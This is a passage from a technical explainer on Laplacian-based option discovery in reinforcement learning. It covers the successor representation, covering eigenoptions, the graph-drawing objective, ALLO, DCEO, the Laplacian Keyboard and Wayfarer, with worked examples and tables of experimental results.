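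The learned eigenvectors were unreliable at short range, according to the abstract listed by the Montreal AI institute Mila. They gave the right general direction, but the reward for an individual step could be wrong. HNEO therefore adds a bonus for reaching novel observations to each option's eigenvector reward. Vijayan and colleagues found this bonus essential for stable learning.

Lintunen and Machado compared HNEO with an earlier Laplacian method that works from pixels and with a direct extension of NEO. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best version of HNEO scored about 1.8 times as much as either. In Venture, another Atari game with sparse rewards, it scored 1,135 and both of the others scored close to zero. The human reference score they use for Venture is 1,187.5. Across seven hard games from ProcGen, a collection with program-generated levels, HNEO's combined score was about 3.5 times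 that of the earlier Laplacian method and 5.6 times that of the direct extension of NEO.

The direct extension therefore did worse on ProcGen than the older method, even though it directed its options towards novelty. This suggests that the bonus accounts for much of HNEO's gain. Agents without options can also use novelty bonuses, so comparing HNEO with such an agent would show how much the options contribute.

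## The successor representation and repeated discovery

Computing eigenoptions requires the eigenvectors of the state graph, which an exploring agent does not have. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, describes each state by the states that tend to follow it. It provides the same eigenvectors, and the agent can learn it by making a small correction after every step. The agent can therefore start computing options before it has seen the whole environment, use them to explore, and then compute better ones.

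### Counting future visits

The successor representation is a matrix $\Psi$ with one row and one column per state. The entry $\Psi(s,s')$ is the number of times the agent can expect to be in $s'$ if it starts in $s$, where a visit after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's policy. The probability of being in $s'$ after $t$ steps is the matching entry of $P^t$, so

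$$\Psi = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$$

The last step holds because multiplying the series by $I - \gamma P$ cancels every term except $I$.

In the six-state example of two triangles joined by an edge, suppose an agent starts in state 1 and moves at random, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its expected discounted visits to states 1 to 6 are about 2.60, 1.91, 2.46, 1.45, 0.79 and 0.79. They add up to 10, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and about 70% of them are in the triangle where the agent started.

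The matrix also gives the value of each state under the same policy. If $r$ lists the expected reward for one step from each state, the values are $\Psi r$. For example, if the only reward is 1 for every step that starts in state 6, state 1 has a value of 0.79. When the reward changes, the agent can compute the new values without learning $\Psi$ again.

An agent that does not know $P$ can learn $\Psi$ one transition at a time. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, it corrects the whole row for $s$:

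$$\Psi(s,j) \leftarrow \Psi(s,j) + \eta\left[\mathbb{1}\{s=j\} + \gamma \Psi(s',j) - \Psi(s,j)\right] \quad \text{for every state } j$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathbb{1}\{s=j\}$ is 1 if $j$ is the state the agent has just left and 0 otherwise. This update has the same form as the Q-learning correction, with visits in place of rewards and no maximum over actions. Suppose all entries start at 0 and $\eta = 0.1$. A step from 3 to 4 raises $\Psi(3,3)$ to 0.1. A step back from 4 to 3 raises $\Psi(4,4)$ to 0.1 and $\Psi(4,3)$ to $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$, so $\Psi$ now predicts some future visits to state 3 from state 4.

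### Why the eigenvectors match the Laplacian's

Suppose $f$ is an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\nu$, so that $Pf = \nu f$. Then $(I - \gamma P)f = (1 - \gamma\nu)f$, and inverting the matrix inverts the number:

$$\Psi f = \frac{1}{1-\gamma\nu}\, f$$

The successor representation therefore has the same eigenvectors as $P$. Its eigenvalues are in the same order too, because $1/(1-\gamma\nu)$ rises with $\nu$.

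For a random walk on a graph, $P = D^{-1}A$, whose eigenvalues are 1 minus those of the normalised Laplacian $\mathcal{L}$. The smoothest eigenvectors, which have the smallest eigenvalues in the Laplacian, have the largest ones in the successor representation. In the six-state example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the eigenvalues are:

| Transition matrix $P$ | Normalised Laplacian | Successor representation |
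|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.795 | 0.205 | 3.52 |
| −0.167 | 1.167 | 0.87 |
| −0.5 (twice) | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| −0.629 | 1.629 | 0.64 |

If $f$ is an eigenvector of $\Psi$, then $D^{1/2}f$ is the matching eigenvector of $\mathcal{L}$, with each state's value multiplied by the square root of its number of edges. In the example, the second eigenvector of $\Psi$ is proportional to (1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1), and the second eigenvector of $\mathcal{L}$ is proportional to (1, 1, 0.72, −0.72, −1, −1). Both give the same two eigenoptions.

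In a grid where an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, $\Psi$ has exactly the same eigenvectors as the plain Laplacian $L = D - A$, because each of the four moves has probability 1/4 and so $P = I - L/4$. This accounts for a small difference in the options. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the four-room grid, eigenoptions from the normalised Laplacian stop one cell short of the corners. A corner cell has only two edges, so the normalisation gives it a smaller value than its neighbours.

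The match with the Laplacian requires deterministic actions, moves that can be undone in one step, and a uniform policy over the same number of actions in every state. Without these conditions, the successor representation still exists, since it needs only $P$, but its eigenvectors may be complex. Machado and colleagues encountered this problem in their 2021 article when they added options that were available only in some states. They averaged the estimated matrix with its transpose, $(\Psi + \Psi^\top)/2$, to keep the eigenvectors real.

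### Learning it from random steps and from pixels

The incidence table described earlier includes each distinct transition once, however often it occurs. In an environment where actions sometimes slip, a rare slip counts as much as the usual outcome. The successor representation averages over the transitions that occur, so a rare slip has little weight. It also takes a fixed amount of memory, whereas the table grows with every new transition.

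Machado and colleagues tested how much experience the successor representation needs in the four-room grid, where an agent moved at random in episodes of 100 steps. After 500 episodes, the first eigenvectors were almost perfect. After 100 episodes, the agent had not learned the structure of all four rooms, yet the eigenoptions still cut the diffusion time considerably and sped up Q-learning. They suspected this was because the first option led to places the agent had never visited.

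For Atari games, Machado and colleagues replaced the matrix with a neural network. One part of the network turns the screen into a list of features $\phi(s)$, and another predicts the successor features $\psi(s)$, the discounted sum of each feature's future values. A network trained only to make $\psi$ consistent from one step to the next could succeed by setting every feature to zero. They therefore trained the features to predict the next screen from the current one and the action, and did not let the errors in $\psi$ change them.

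The network learned from 500,000 random steps in each of four games. The agent then took another 50,000 random steps, and the network's predictions for the states it visited became the rows of a matrix, from which the eigenvectors were computed. To save computation, the researchers did not train option policies. Instead, each option used the game emulator to look one step ahead and picked the move with the highest eigenpurpose reward.

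In Bank Heist, Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge, some of these options took the character to a particular place and kept it there. In Montezuma's Revenge, these places included several of the subgoals that h-DQN's designers had chosen, but not the key. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, only two options were meaningful, probably because avoiding cars takes more than one step of foresight. The evidence is pictures of selected options near the start of each game, without scores.

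### The discovery cycle

All of that Atari data came from random play, so none of the options could lead to a room that random play never reaches. Most methods that train a network to approximate Laplacian eigenvectors have the same difficulty. The survey by Klissarov and colleagues points out that these methods assume the agent can sample uniformly from the whole state space, which it could do only if it had already explored it all.

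The 2021 article by Machado and colleagues addresses this with the discovery cycle. The agent gathers experience, learns a representation from it, derives an intrinsic reward, and trains an option to maximise that reward. It adds the option to its choices and starts again. Each option only has to take the agent slightly beyond its usual range, because the next round of experience will start from there. Deep covering options follow the same cycle.

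The six-state example shows how even a poor representation can help. Suppose the agent has taken every possible step from states 1, 2 and 3 once, including the step from 3 to 4, where its episode ended. It has never taken a step from states 4, 5 or 6, so their rows in $\Psi$ are still zero. Once the other rows have settled, the top eigenvector of $\Psi$ is about (0.62, 0.62, 0.47, 0, 0, 0). Its values are no longer the same in every state because the agent's record is incomplete.

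With its sign reversed, this eigenvector rises from state 1 to state 3 to state 4. The eigenoption therefore crosses the bottleneck and ends in state 4, at the edge of what the agent has learned. From there, two of the three random moves lead into the right triangle. With the original sign, the option would lead back to states 1 and 2.

### Covering eigenoptions

Machado and colleagues ran the cycle with covering options, which worked badly when the agent had to learn the successor representation from samples. A covering option can start in only one state, so the agent seldom used it, and the next cycle often produced a similar option. The average diffusion time rose well above that of primitive actions. Eigenoptions worked much better because they can start in almost any state.

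The result was an algorithm called covering eigenoptions, which adds one eigenoption per cycle:

1. The agent acts at random for one episode. At each decision, it picks an option with probability 5% and a primitive action otherwise.
2. It stores every transition, including those made while an option runs, and updates the successor representation from all the data so far.
3. It takes the top eigenvector and sets its sign so that the entries add up to a negative number. Often-visited states then have the lowest values.
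4. It learns the option's policy by Q-learning from the stored transitions, without taking any new steps.

The agent picks options with lower probability than primitive actions because options last longer and would otherwise take up most of its time. It adds only a few options per cycle because the chance of picking any particular one would soon be tiny if it added many. Learning the policy from stored data keeps the option within states for which the eigenvector has meaningful values.

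The test used the four-room grid with episodes of 100 steps, all starting in the top right corner, so the agent could not visit every cell in one episode. Machado and colleagues counted actual steps, not decisions, until it had visited every cell at least once. These are the results of 100 runs:

| | Covering eigenoptions | Random primitive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 2,301.2 | 27,032.3 |
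| Median | 2,069.5 | 22,397 |
| Standard deviation | 830.2 | 16,961.0 |
| Fastest run | 1,067 | 3,328 |
| Slowest run | 5,793 | 95,118 |

The average fell by a factor of almost 12 and took about 23 cycles. In one run, the first option led towards the doorway between the two right-hand rooms. From there, random moves took the agent into the lower right room, where it collected the data for an option towards another doorway. By the fourth episode it had entered all four rooms. Machado and colleagues chose this run because it was easy to follow, and the agent does not always get that far in four episodes.

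The algorithm needed fewer steps but more computation. In every cycle, it passed over all its data 100 times to update the successor representation and 1,000 times to learn the option's policy. The experiment did not include an agent that seeks out rarely visited states without using options.

The cycle can also run without the successor representation. Wayfarer, for instance, runs it continuously on Atari games with a network that estimates Laplacian eigenvectors. Options can also be used to build a new representation, as in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026), which builds a successor representation from eigenoptions.

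### Combining options with the option keyboard

In every cycle, the agent must learn another policy. The option keyboard, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines existing options into new ones without further experience. Earlier work had applied it to hand-written options, and the 2021 article by Machado and colleagues applied it to eigenoptions.

Suppose the agent has $d$ eigenoptions with eigenvectors $e_1, \dots, e_d$. For each option $i$, it also computes $q_i^j(s,a)$, the return from following option $i$ when the reward comes from eigenvector $j$ instead of its own. Ten options require 100 of these tables. The designer then picks a list of weights $w$ and asks for an option that climbs the combined vector $c = w_1 e_1 + \dots + w_d e_d$. The reward for climbing $c$ is the same weighted sum of the separate rewards, and so is the value of each existing option:

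$$q_i^c(s,a) = \sum_j w_j\, q_i^j(s,a)$$

In each state, the new option looks up $q_i^c(s,a)$ for every option and action and takes the action with the highest value. It ends by the same rule as an eigenoption. Barreto and colleagues proved that a policy built this way does at least as well on the combined reward as any of the options it draws on. It may do worse than the best policy for $c$, which the agent would have to learn from scratch.

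In an open room of 10 by 10 cells, adding pairs of the first four eigenoptions produced options that moved the agent up, down, left or right. For instance, adding an option that heads for the top right corner to one that heads for the bottom right would give an option that heads right. Machado and colleagues then took ten eigenoptions and tried every combination with weights of 0 or 1. Combinations often cancelled out or duplicated one another, but 115 distinct options remained in the open room and 137 in the four-room grid. In the open room, the ten eigenoptions ended in 16 cells, while the combinations ended in 96 of the 100.

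The combinations also reduce the number of options the agent must learn before exploration improves. The next table shows how many eigenoptions were needed before the average diffusion time fell below that of primitive actions.

| Options available | Open room | Four rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenoptions alone | 10 | 12 |
| With combinations, weights 0 or 1 | 7 | 7 |
| With combinations, weights −1, 0 or 1 | 4 | 4 |

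A weight of −1 reverses an eigenvector, so the agent needs to learn only one option from each.

These results use exact eigenvectors. Machado and colleagues did not test combinations inside the discovery cycle, where the base options would be less accurate. The large number of combinations could also be a problem for an agent that learns a value for every option. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) describes another approach, in which a learned policy sets the weights separately in each state. This approach's advantage over competing methods grew with the number of reward features that the weights combine.

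### Learning option values while the options change

Kotamreddy and Machado computed the eigenoptions in advance from the whole grid and found that learning option values helped. They then ran a harder test in which the agent discovered its own options.

The algorithm, value-aware covering eigenoptions (VACE), adds one eigenoption every 1,000 steps and immediately starts learning its value. Kotamreddy and Machado compared it with covering eigenoptions that the agent used only for exploration, over 100 runs in the same four-room and nine-room grids. VACE learned slightly faster in the four-room grid, while the averages were similar in the nine-room grid. There, VACE did better in most runs and had a slightly better median, but did much worse in a few.

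The two agents differ in how much control they give to options. Both follow their current value estimates 95% of the time. In the agent that only explores with options, those estimates don't include options, so it can choose one only in the remaining 5% of choices. VACE also estimates the values of options, so it can choose them in the 95% as well. If it overestimates an option's value, it may choose that option repeatedly, and each time the option controls many steps, whereas a wrong primitive action lasts only one step.

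In one of the bad runs, the agent got close to the goal early on, but it chose another option that took it away before it had made enough random moves to reach the goal. It kept switching from one option to the next, with no reward to correct its estimates until it reached the goal. In a typical run, VACE had a path of positive values from the start to the goal by episode 20.

The effects also carry over between cycles because the options determine where the agent goes, and its experience there shapes the next successor representation, which produces the next option. Eigenoptions computed in advance avoid this problem because they come from the complete grid and the agent has already learned their policies.

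Kotamreddy and Machado also tested option values in the same grids with 52 by 52 pixel images as input. These tests used exact eigenvectors instead of online discovery, and the agent had as many options as in the earlier tests with options computed in advance. The table compares learning option values with using the same kind of options only for exploration.

| Input | Source of the options | Four rooms | Nine rooms |
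|---|---|---|---|
| Exact states | Computed in advance | Faster in nearly all layouts | Faster in nearly all layouts |
| Exact states | Discovered every 1,000 steps | Slightly faster | Similar average, slightly better median, a few very bad runs |
| Pixels | Computed in advance, exact policies | No difference | Slightly better |
| Pixels | Exact eigenvectors, policies learned by a network | Similar in most layouts | Similar in most layouts |

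With exact option policies, the gain when learning from pixels was small, perhaps because neural networks learn values so slowly that better exploration matters more than faster credit assignment. With learned policies, it was hard to determine when an option should end. An exact eigenoption ends where no action has a positive value, but this test is unreliable in a network because one update shifts the estimates for many states at once. Ending each option with probability 0.1 per step made learning slow and erratic, so Kotamreddy and Machado chose to end every option after 10 steps.

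The learned policies chose the same actions as the exact ones, but because each option had a fixed length, it could keep pushing the agent into a wall or around a loop until it ended. Kotamreddy and Machado suggest letting the agent interrupt such options, as Sutton and colleagues did in 1999.

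## Learning Laplacian options with neural networks

Kotamreddy and Machado computed the eigenvectors exactly, even in their tests with pixel images, because their grids were small enough to list every cell. Video games and robot simulations have too many states to list, so a neural network has to estimate each eigenvector's value at each state from what the agent observes. Researchers call the resulting functions eigenfunctions because they give a value for any observation, including one the agent has never seen.

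### Why eigendecomposition fails

Eigendecomposition, the standard way to compute eigenvectors, works on a matrix with one row and one column per state. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states take about a thousand times as long. If positions vary continuously, there is no finite matrix to decompose.

The incidence table and the deep successor representation avoid this by using one column per feature. But Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018) point out in *The Laplacian in RL* that both still require a final decomposition, which is poorly suited to an agent that keeps receiving new data.

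### The graph-drawing objective

Wu and colleagues replaced the decomposition with a training objective. The smoothest eigenvectors have the smallest total squared change $f^\top L f$ across the edges of the state graph, so a network can approximate them by learning outputs that change as little as possible from one observation to the next. The idea comes from graph drawing, which places the nodes of a graph so that connected nodes lie close together.

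The network has $d$ outputs, $f_1$ to $f_d$. For transitions from $s$ to $s'$ in the agent's experience, it minimises

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{d} \left(f_k(s) - f_k(s')\right)^2\right]$$

On its own, $G$ has a useless solution, which is to output 0 everywhere. The outputs must therefore also be orthonormal, meaning that the square of each output averages 1 over the agent's experience and the product of two different outputs averages 0. Enforcing this exactly over a huge state space is impractical, so Wu and colleagues add a penalty for violations:

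$$\tilde{G} = G + b\sum_{j,k} \left(m_{jk} - \delta_{jk}\right)^2$$

Here $m_{jk}$ is the average product of outputs $j$ and $k$ over the experience, $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise, and $b$ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent has to estimate $m_{jk}$ from samples, and squaring a noisy estimate gives too high a result on average. Wu and colleagues therefore draw two states $u$ and $v$ independently, estimate each violation once from each state, and multiply the two estimates.

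If $\phi(s)$ is the list of all the outputs for $s$, these products add up to

$$\left(\phi(u)\cdot\phi(v)\right)^2 - |\phi(u)|^2 - |\phi(v)|^2 + d$$

Training makes the network's outputs for successive observations more similar. For randomly paired states, it pushes the two output vectors towards right angles and away from zero. Deep covering options use the same approach with only one output besides the constant one.

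Wu and colleagues tested the objective in a four-room grid of 152 cells. The network received the cell's number, its coordinates or a 15-by-15-pixel picture. With each type of input, it came closer to the best possible value of $G$ than the incidence table or the deep successor representation did, even though the older methods had proofs for cell numbers.

### Any rotation does equally well

The objective determines the space spanned by the $d$ smoothest eigenvectors but not the individual eigenvectors, because rotating the outputs mixes them without changing their lengths, the right angles between them, or $G$.

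In the six-state example, the smallest three eigenvalues are 0, 0.44 and 3, so a network with three outputs can reach a total squared change of 3.44 at best. One solution gives each output its own eigenvector. Another keeps the constant output but replaces the other two with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. One of these mixtures is about (0.53, 0.53, −0.22, −0.59, −0.12, −0.12). Each mixture has a squared change of 1.72, so the total is still 3.44, but neither mixture increases smoothly from one triangle to the other.

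This does no harm if the agent uses only the distance between two states' outputs, because rotation preserves distances. Wu and colleagues used these distances as an extra reward for approaching a goal, which sped up learning in mazes and in simulated robot navigation. Rotation is a problem for eigenoptions, because each one moves the agent toward higher values of a single output.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, removed the ambiguity by giving each output's total a weight $c_i$:

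$$\min_{f_1,\dots,f_d} \; \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i\, f_i^\top L f_i \quad \text{with } c_1 > c_2 > \dots > c_d > 0$$

The outputs must still be orthonormal. Because roughness in the first output has the largest weight, the weighted sum of roughness is smallest when the first output is the smoothest eigenvector, the second is the next smoothest, and so on. With weights 3, 2 and 1 in the example, the sum is $2 \times 0.44 + 3 = 3.88$ for the correct order and $3 \times 1.72 = 5.16$ for the mixtures. Wang and colleagues proved that the eigenvectors are the only minimum, apart from their signs, if the $d$ smallest eigenvalues all differ and the outputs are combinations of the matching eigenvectors.

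They scored how well ten learned outputs matched the true eigenvectors, from 0 to 1. In two grids and two continuous mazes, Wu and colleagues' objective scored between 0.22 and 0.31. The weighted version scored at least 0.96 in every test except one continuous maze, where it scored 0.78. It also produced options that explored better.

### ALLO

Wang and colleagues' proof assumes exactly orthonormal outputs, but the network is trained with a penalty instead. Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023) showed in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* that, with a penalty, gradient descent can still settle on rotated eigenvectors, whatever the weights $c_i$.

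The penalty also shrinks the outputs. Let $n$ be the average square of one output, which should be 1, and suppose the output has the shape of an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Training then minimises $\lambda n + b(n-1)^2$, and the minimum is at

$$n = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2b}$$

With $b = 2$, the second eigenvector of the six-state example settles at $n = 0.89$, and an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3 settles at $n = 0.25$. With $b = 1$, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 3 shrinks to zero. A very large $b$ would prevent this shrinkage, but it makes neural networks train badly. The best $b$ varies between environments, and researchers had found it by comparing the outputs with the true eigenvectors, which the method is supposed to supply.

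Gomez and colleagues made two changes to the original objective and called the result the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO):

$$\max_{\beta}\,\min_{f}\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} \langle f_i, L f_i\rangle + \sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{k=1}^{j} \left[\beta_{jk}\left(\langle f_j, [\![f_k]\!]\rangle - \delta_{jk}\right) + b\left(\langle f_j, [\![f_k]\!]\rangle - \delta_{jk}\right)^2\right]$$

The angle brackets stand for the average product of two functions, so orthonormality means $\langle f_j, f_k\rangle = \delta_{jk}$.

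The double square brackets mark a **stop-gradient**, which means the training software treats whatever is inside them as a constant when it works out how to adjust the network. If outputs 1 and 2 overlap, the penalty in the older objectives changes both, while the penalty in ALLO changes only output 2. Output 1 therefore trains as if it were alone, and the smoothest function it can learn is the first eigenvector. Output 2 then has to be as smooth as possible while staying at right angles to output 1, which makes it the second eigenvector, and so on. All the outputs train at the same time, but each one adapts only to those before it.

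The numbers $\beta_{jk}$, called **dual variables**, remove the shrinkage. Training raises $\beta_{jk}$ while $\langle f_j, f_k\rangle$ is too large and lowers it while it is too small, so $\beta_{jk}$ stops changing only when the constraint holds exactly. At that point the penalty term has no effect, and the pull of $\beta_{jj}$ exactly balances the pressure to make $f_j$ smoother:

$$2Lf_j + \beta_{jj} f_j = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \beta_{jj} = -2\lambda_j$$

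Each eigenvalue can therefore be calculated from a dual variable. For the second output in the six-state example, the dual variable would converge to about −0.88, which gives the eigenvalue of 0.44.

Training would also stop if the outputs were true eigenvectors in the wrong order, but Gomez and colleagues proved that such a state is unstable. If output 1 has the shape of the second eigenvector, any trace of the first eigenvector in it makes it smoother, so the trace grows. The correct order is the only stable one if no eigenvalue repeats and $b$ is greater than 2.

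For the main test, Gomez and colleagues chose the settings on three grids, then used them on twelve, with 60 runs of each method. The weighted objective failed completely in the two smallest mazes and partly in the two largest environments. ALLO closely matched the true eigenvectors in eleven of the twelve, and in the other, a symmetric arrangement of rooms, it still did better than the weighted objective. Symmetry tends to produce repeated eigenvalues, which the theorem excludes. ALLO's eigenvalue estimates were also more accurate than those of an earlier method.

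Gomez and colleagues tested ALLO in a single maze by removing its parts one at a time. Removing the dual variables did not make the eigenvectors less accurate, but without them ALLO gives no estimate of the eigenvalues. Steadily increasing $b$ during training and using the stop-gradient both mattered.

### When the agent's behaviour changes

In all these tests, the data was gathered beforehand by an agent that started in random places and acted at random. An agent that explores from one starting point has no such dataset and must learn the eigenfunctions while its data changes.

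The Laplacian changes with the policy because it depends on how likely the agent is to move between each pair of states, and an agent heading for a goal moves differently from one that wanders. Reaching new states causes a larger change. Suppose an agent in the six-state example has seen only the left triangle. Its second eigenvector might be (0.71, −0.71, 0), which separates state 1 from state 2. Once the agent has crossed the bottleneck and seen all six states, the second eigenvector is 0.46 in both. The network has to discard a distinction it had learned correctly, and an option built on that output changes from moving within the left triangle to moving between the triangles.

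*Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning* (2022) attributes this instability to the orthonormality constraint. It keeps the term that pulls successive observations together but replaces the constraint with a general term that pushes random pairs of states apart. The target then moves less, but the outputs are no longer eigenvectors.

Ahmed, Bhargav and Ghasemi (2025), in *Online Laplacian-Based Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the eigenvectors and asked whether a representation can still converge while the agent learns its policy. They trained an asymmetric version of the graph-drawing objective by projected gradient descent, which moves the solution back into an allowed set after each training step. They proved that this converges under mild assumptions, and in their simulations the outputs approached the true Laplacian representation. The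 result covers the representation, not the options an agent might derive from it.

### Deep covering eigenoptions

Klissarov and Machado had already trained eigenfunctions during learning, without such a guarantee. Their algorithm, deep covering eigenoptions (DCEO), adapts covering eigenoptions to neural networks and uses the weighted objective of Wang and colleagues.

For each eigenfunction, the agent trains an option on the matching eigenpurpose. A network's value estimates are too inaccurate for the exact termination rule, so the option instead ends with probability 1/10 at each step and lasts ten steps on average.

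A separate network learns the task using double DQN, an improved form of the deep Q-network. When the agent is not running an option, it chooses as follows:

1. With probability $1-\epsilon$, it takes the primitive action with the highest estimated value.
2. Otherwise it explores. With probability $\mu$, it picks an option at random and follows it until it ends. If not, it takes one random primitive action.

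The agent never estimates the value of an option. Options affect learning only by changing the experience from which the agent learns the values of primitive actions. Klissarov and Machado also kept the networks for the task separate from those for the eigenfunctions and options, so that any gain had to come from better exploration.

In the first version, the agent discovered options in an initial phase and then kept them fixed. In the second, it started with random eigenfunctions and options and trained everything at once. This fully online version did about as well and needed no separate phase, so Klissarov and Machado used it in the later experiments.

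The first tests used a grid of nine rooms, a maze, and a simplified Rubik's cube with two cubes per side. A random action replaced the agent's choice 15% of the time. In the two grids the agent saw only pixels. The comparison agents explored in other ways:

- by choosing random primitive actions
- by repeating a random action several times
- by earning a bonus for rarely visited states, with exact visit counts that a real agent would not have
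- by earning a bonus for observations that a network predicts badly, a method called random network distillation (RND)
- by using skills from DIAYN

Over 30 runs, DCEO did at least as well as the exact counts and RND, even after allowing for the steps spent on discovery. Its largest lead was in the maze. DIAYN did not improve on random primitive actions. On the Rubik's cube, the task network failed to learn with any form of exploration, so Klissarov and Machado used a table of values instead.

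Because options persist across tasks, they might help when the task changes. To test this, Klissarov and Machado moved the start and the goal of the nine-room grid partway through training without informing the agent. In a harder version, they also closed most of the doorways, which changes the state graph and therefore its eigenvectors. DCEO adapted faster than the other agents in both versions. Novelty bonuses depend on where the agent has already been, so they are less useful after such a change.

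Three further grids contained objects. DCEO had its largest lead in the hardest, where the agent had to break through a wall, pick up a key and leave by a door several rooms away, with no reward until the end. In two navigation tasks with a three-dimensional, first-person view, DCEO was the only agent to earn rewards consistently.

In Montezuma's Revenge, DCEO reached an average score of 2,500 over five runs within a few million steps, about six times what h-DQN earned with its hand-built object detector. In its original experiments, RND took about 200 million steps to pass this score, but it ran for 2 billion steps. Klissarov and Machado could not run DCEO for that long, so the comparison shows that DCEO started faster but not that it would reach a higher final score.

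Klissarov and Machado write that they did not use options for credit assignment or planning, and that their way of choosing between options could still be improved. Lintunen and Machado's Wayfarer trains ALLO while it plays and also learns when to use each option.

### The Laplacian Keyboard

DCEO uses each eigenfunction as a direction for exploration. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, use the eigenfunctions as building blocks for rewards, so that an agent can prepare for tasks it has not yet seen. They write the reward for arriving in a state as a weighted sum:

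$$r(s) \approx w_1 f_1(s) + \dots + w_k f_k(s)$$

With as many eigenvectors as states, the sum can match any reward exactly. With only the smoothest $k$, it can match only rewards that vary smoothly over the state graph. Chandrasekar and Machado proved a bound on how much this can distort the optimal values. If $v^*$ contains the optimal values for the true reward and $v_k^*$ those for the approximation, then

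$$\max_s |v^*(s) - v_k^*(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\|r\|_G}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\lambda_{k+1}}}$$

where $\|r\|_G$ measures how sharply the reward changes between neighbouring states and $\lambda_{k+1}$ is the smallest eigenvalue left out.

The bound can be too loose to help. In the six-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for arriving in state 6, and two eigenvectors, the bound is about 8.9, but no state has a value above 5.3. A reward in a single state is the hardest kind for smooth functions to approximate. The proof also assumes exact eigenvectors, and according to *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training a network to estimate them adds another error.

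In the first stage, the agent trains two networks on a dataset of transitions without rewards. One learns the eigenfunctions with ALLO. The other takes the weights $w$ as an input and learns a policy for every weighted reward at once. In the second stage, when a task arrives, the agent can fit $w$ to a sample of rewards by linear regression and follow the matching policy without further training, which researchers call a zero-shot solution.

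The second stage handles rewards that no single $w$ can match. A meta-policy (a policy over options) learns from the task's reward to pick a new $w$ every five steps. In a four-room grid with five eigenvectors, the zero-shot policy never reached the goal, but three six-step behaviours run in sequence followed a nearly optimal route. Unlike the original option keyboard, this version needs no hand-written reward features or options.

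Chandrasekar and Machado tested it on three simulated bodies, a cheetah, a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker, with four tasks for each. With 50 eigenfunctions, the zero-shot solutions averaged 591, 597 and 588. Forward-backward representations, an established zero-shot method, averaged 622, 612 and 484. The difference between the methods across tasks was not statistically significant. Adding eigenfunctions did not always help, as the four-legged robot did best with one, which captured the height of its torso.

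The next table shows what the meta-policy added after 200,000 steps of practice on each task. The last three columns compare the reward it collected during practice with the reward TD3, a standard algorithm, collected while learning each task from scratch. A number above 1 means the meta-policy collected more.

| Eigenfunctions | Gain over zero-shot: cheetah | Gain: four-legged | Gain: walker | Reward relative to TD3: cheetah | Relative to TD3: four-legged | Relative to TD3: walker |
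|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,701% | 0% | 1,399% | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 15% | 3% | 447% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0% | 26% | 72% | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The gains with one eigenfunction are enormous mostly because the zero-shot solutions barely worked. Even so, the gains show that switching between two opposite behaviours can achieve far more than either alone. With 50 eigenfunctions, the meta-policy added nothing on average for the cheetah, and it did worse than the zero-shot solution when the cheetah had to walk backwards. It could have matched that solution by picking the same $w$ every time, but it did not reliably learn to do so within 200,000 steps. The comparison with TD3 also does not count the experience in the dataset, which TD3 did not have. The agent makes up for this extra experience only if it reuses the behaviours for several tasks.

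A last experiment compared discovered building blocks with hand-written ones. In a 10-by-10 grid, the agent had to collect items in a fixed order. The option keyboard basis received reward features that described the items. The Laplacian Keyboard had only data from a random walk, yet it came close to the same performance, and the gap narrowed during training.

Chandrasekar and Machado name some remaining weaknesses. Every behaviour runs for a fixed number of steps, a reward confined to a small area needs many eigenfunctions, and the method depends on a dataset collected in advance. They suggest gathering the data through a discovery cycle like DCEO's instead.

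### Planning with learned eigenfunctions

Eigenfunctions can also help an agent plan. In decision-time planning, the agent uses a model to look ahead from its current state each time it has to act, and it needs to judge how close each predicted state is to the goal. Gomez and colleagues note that the distance between two states' Laplacian representations tends to follow the number of steps between them, so the agent can use this distance to make that judgment. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) applies the representation to this kind of planning, starting from ALLO to learn it.

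## Wayfarer: discovered options on ten hard Atari games

Wayfarer, which Lintunen and Machado published in October 2026, learns to play Atari games from the screen. As it plays, it learns a Laplacian representation of the game, options derived from that representation, and the value of using each option. DCEO also learned a representation and options as it played, but it ran the options only at random. Wayfarer chooses an option whenever it estimates that the option will bring more reward than any single joystick move. Kotamreddy and Machado tried choosing options this way in small grids and saw little benefit once the agent learned from pixels.

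### Three networks and one stream of play

Wayfarer has three neural networks, each with its own layers for processing the screen. The representation network estimates six eigenfunctions with ALLO, the training objective that keeps eigenfunctions separate and in order. The smoothest is constant and gives the agent no direction, so Wayfarer discards it. The other five give ten options, two each. One option in each pair moves the agent toward higher values of the eigenfunction, and the other moves it toward lower values.

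The skill network learns the policies of all ten options. The reward for each option is its eigenpurpose, the change in the option's eigenfunction from one observation to the next.

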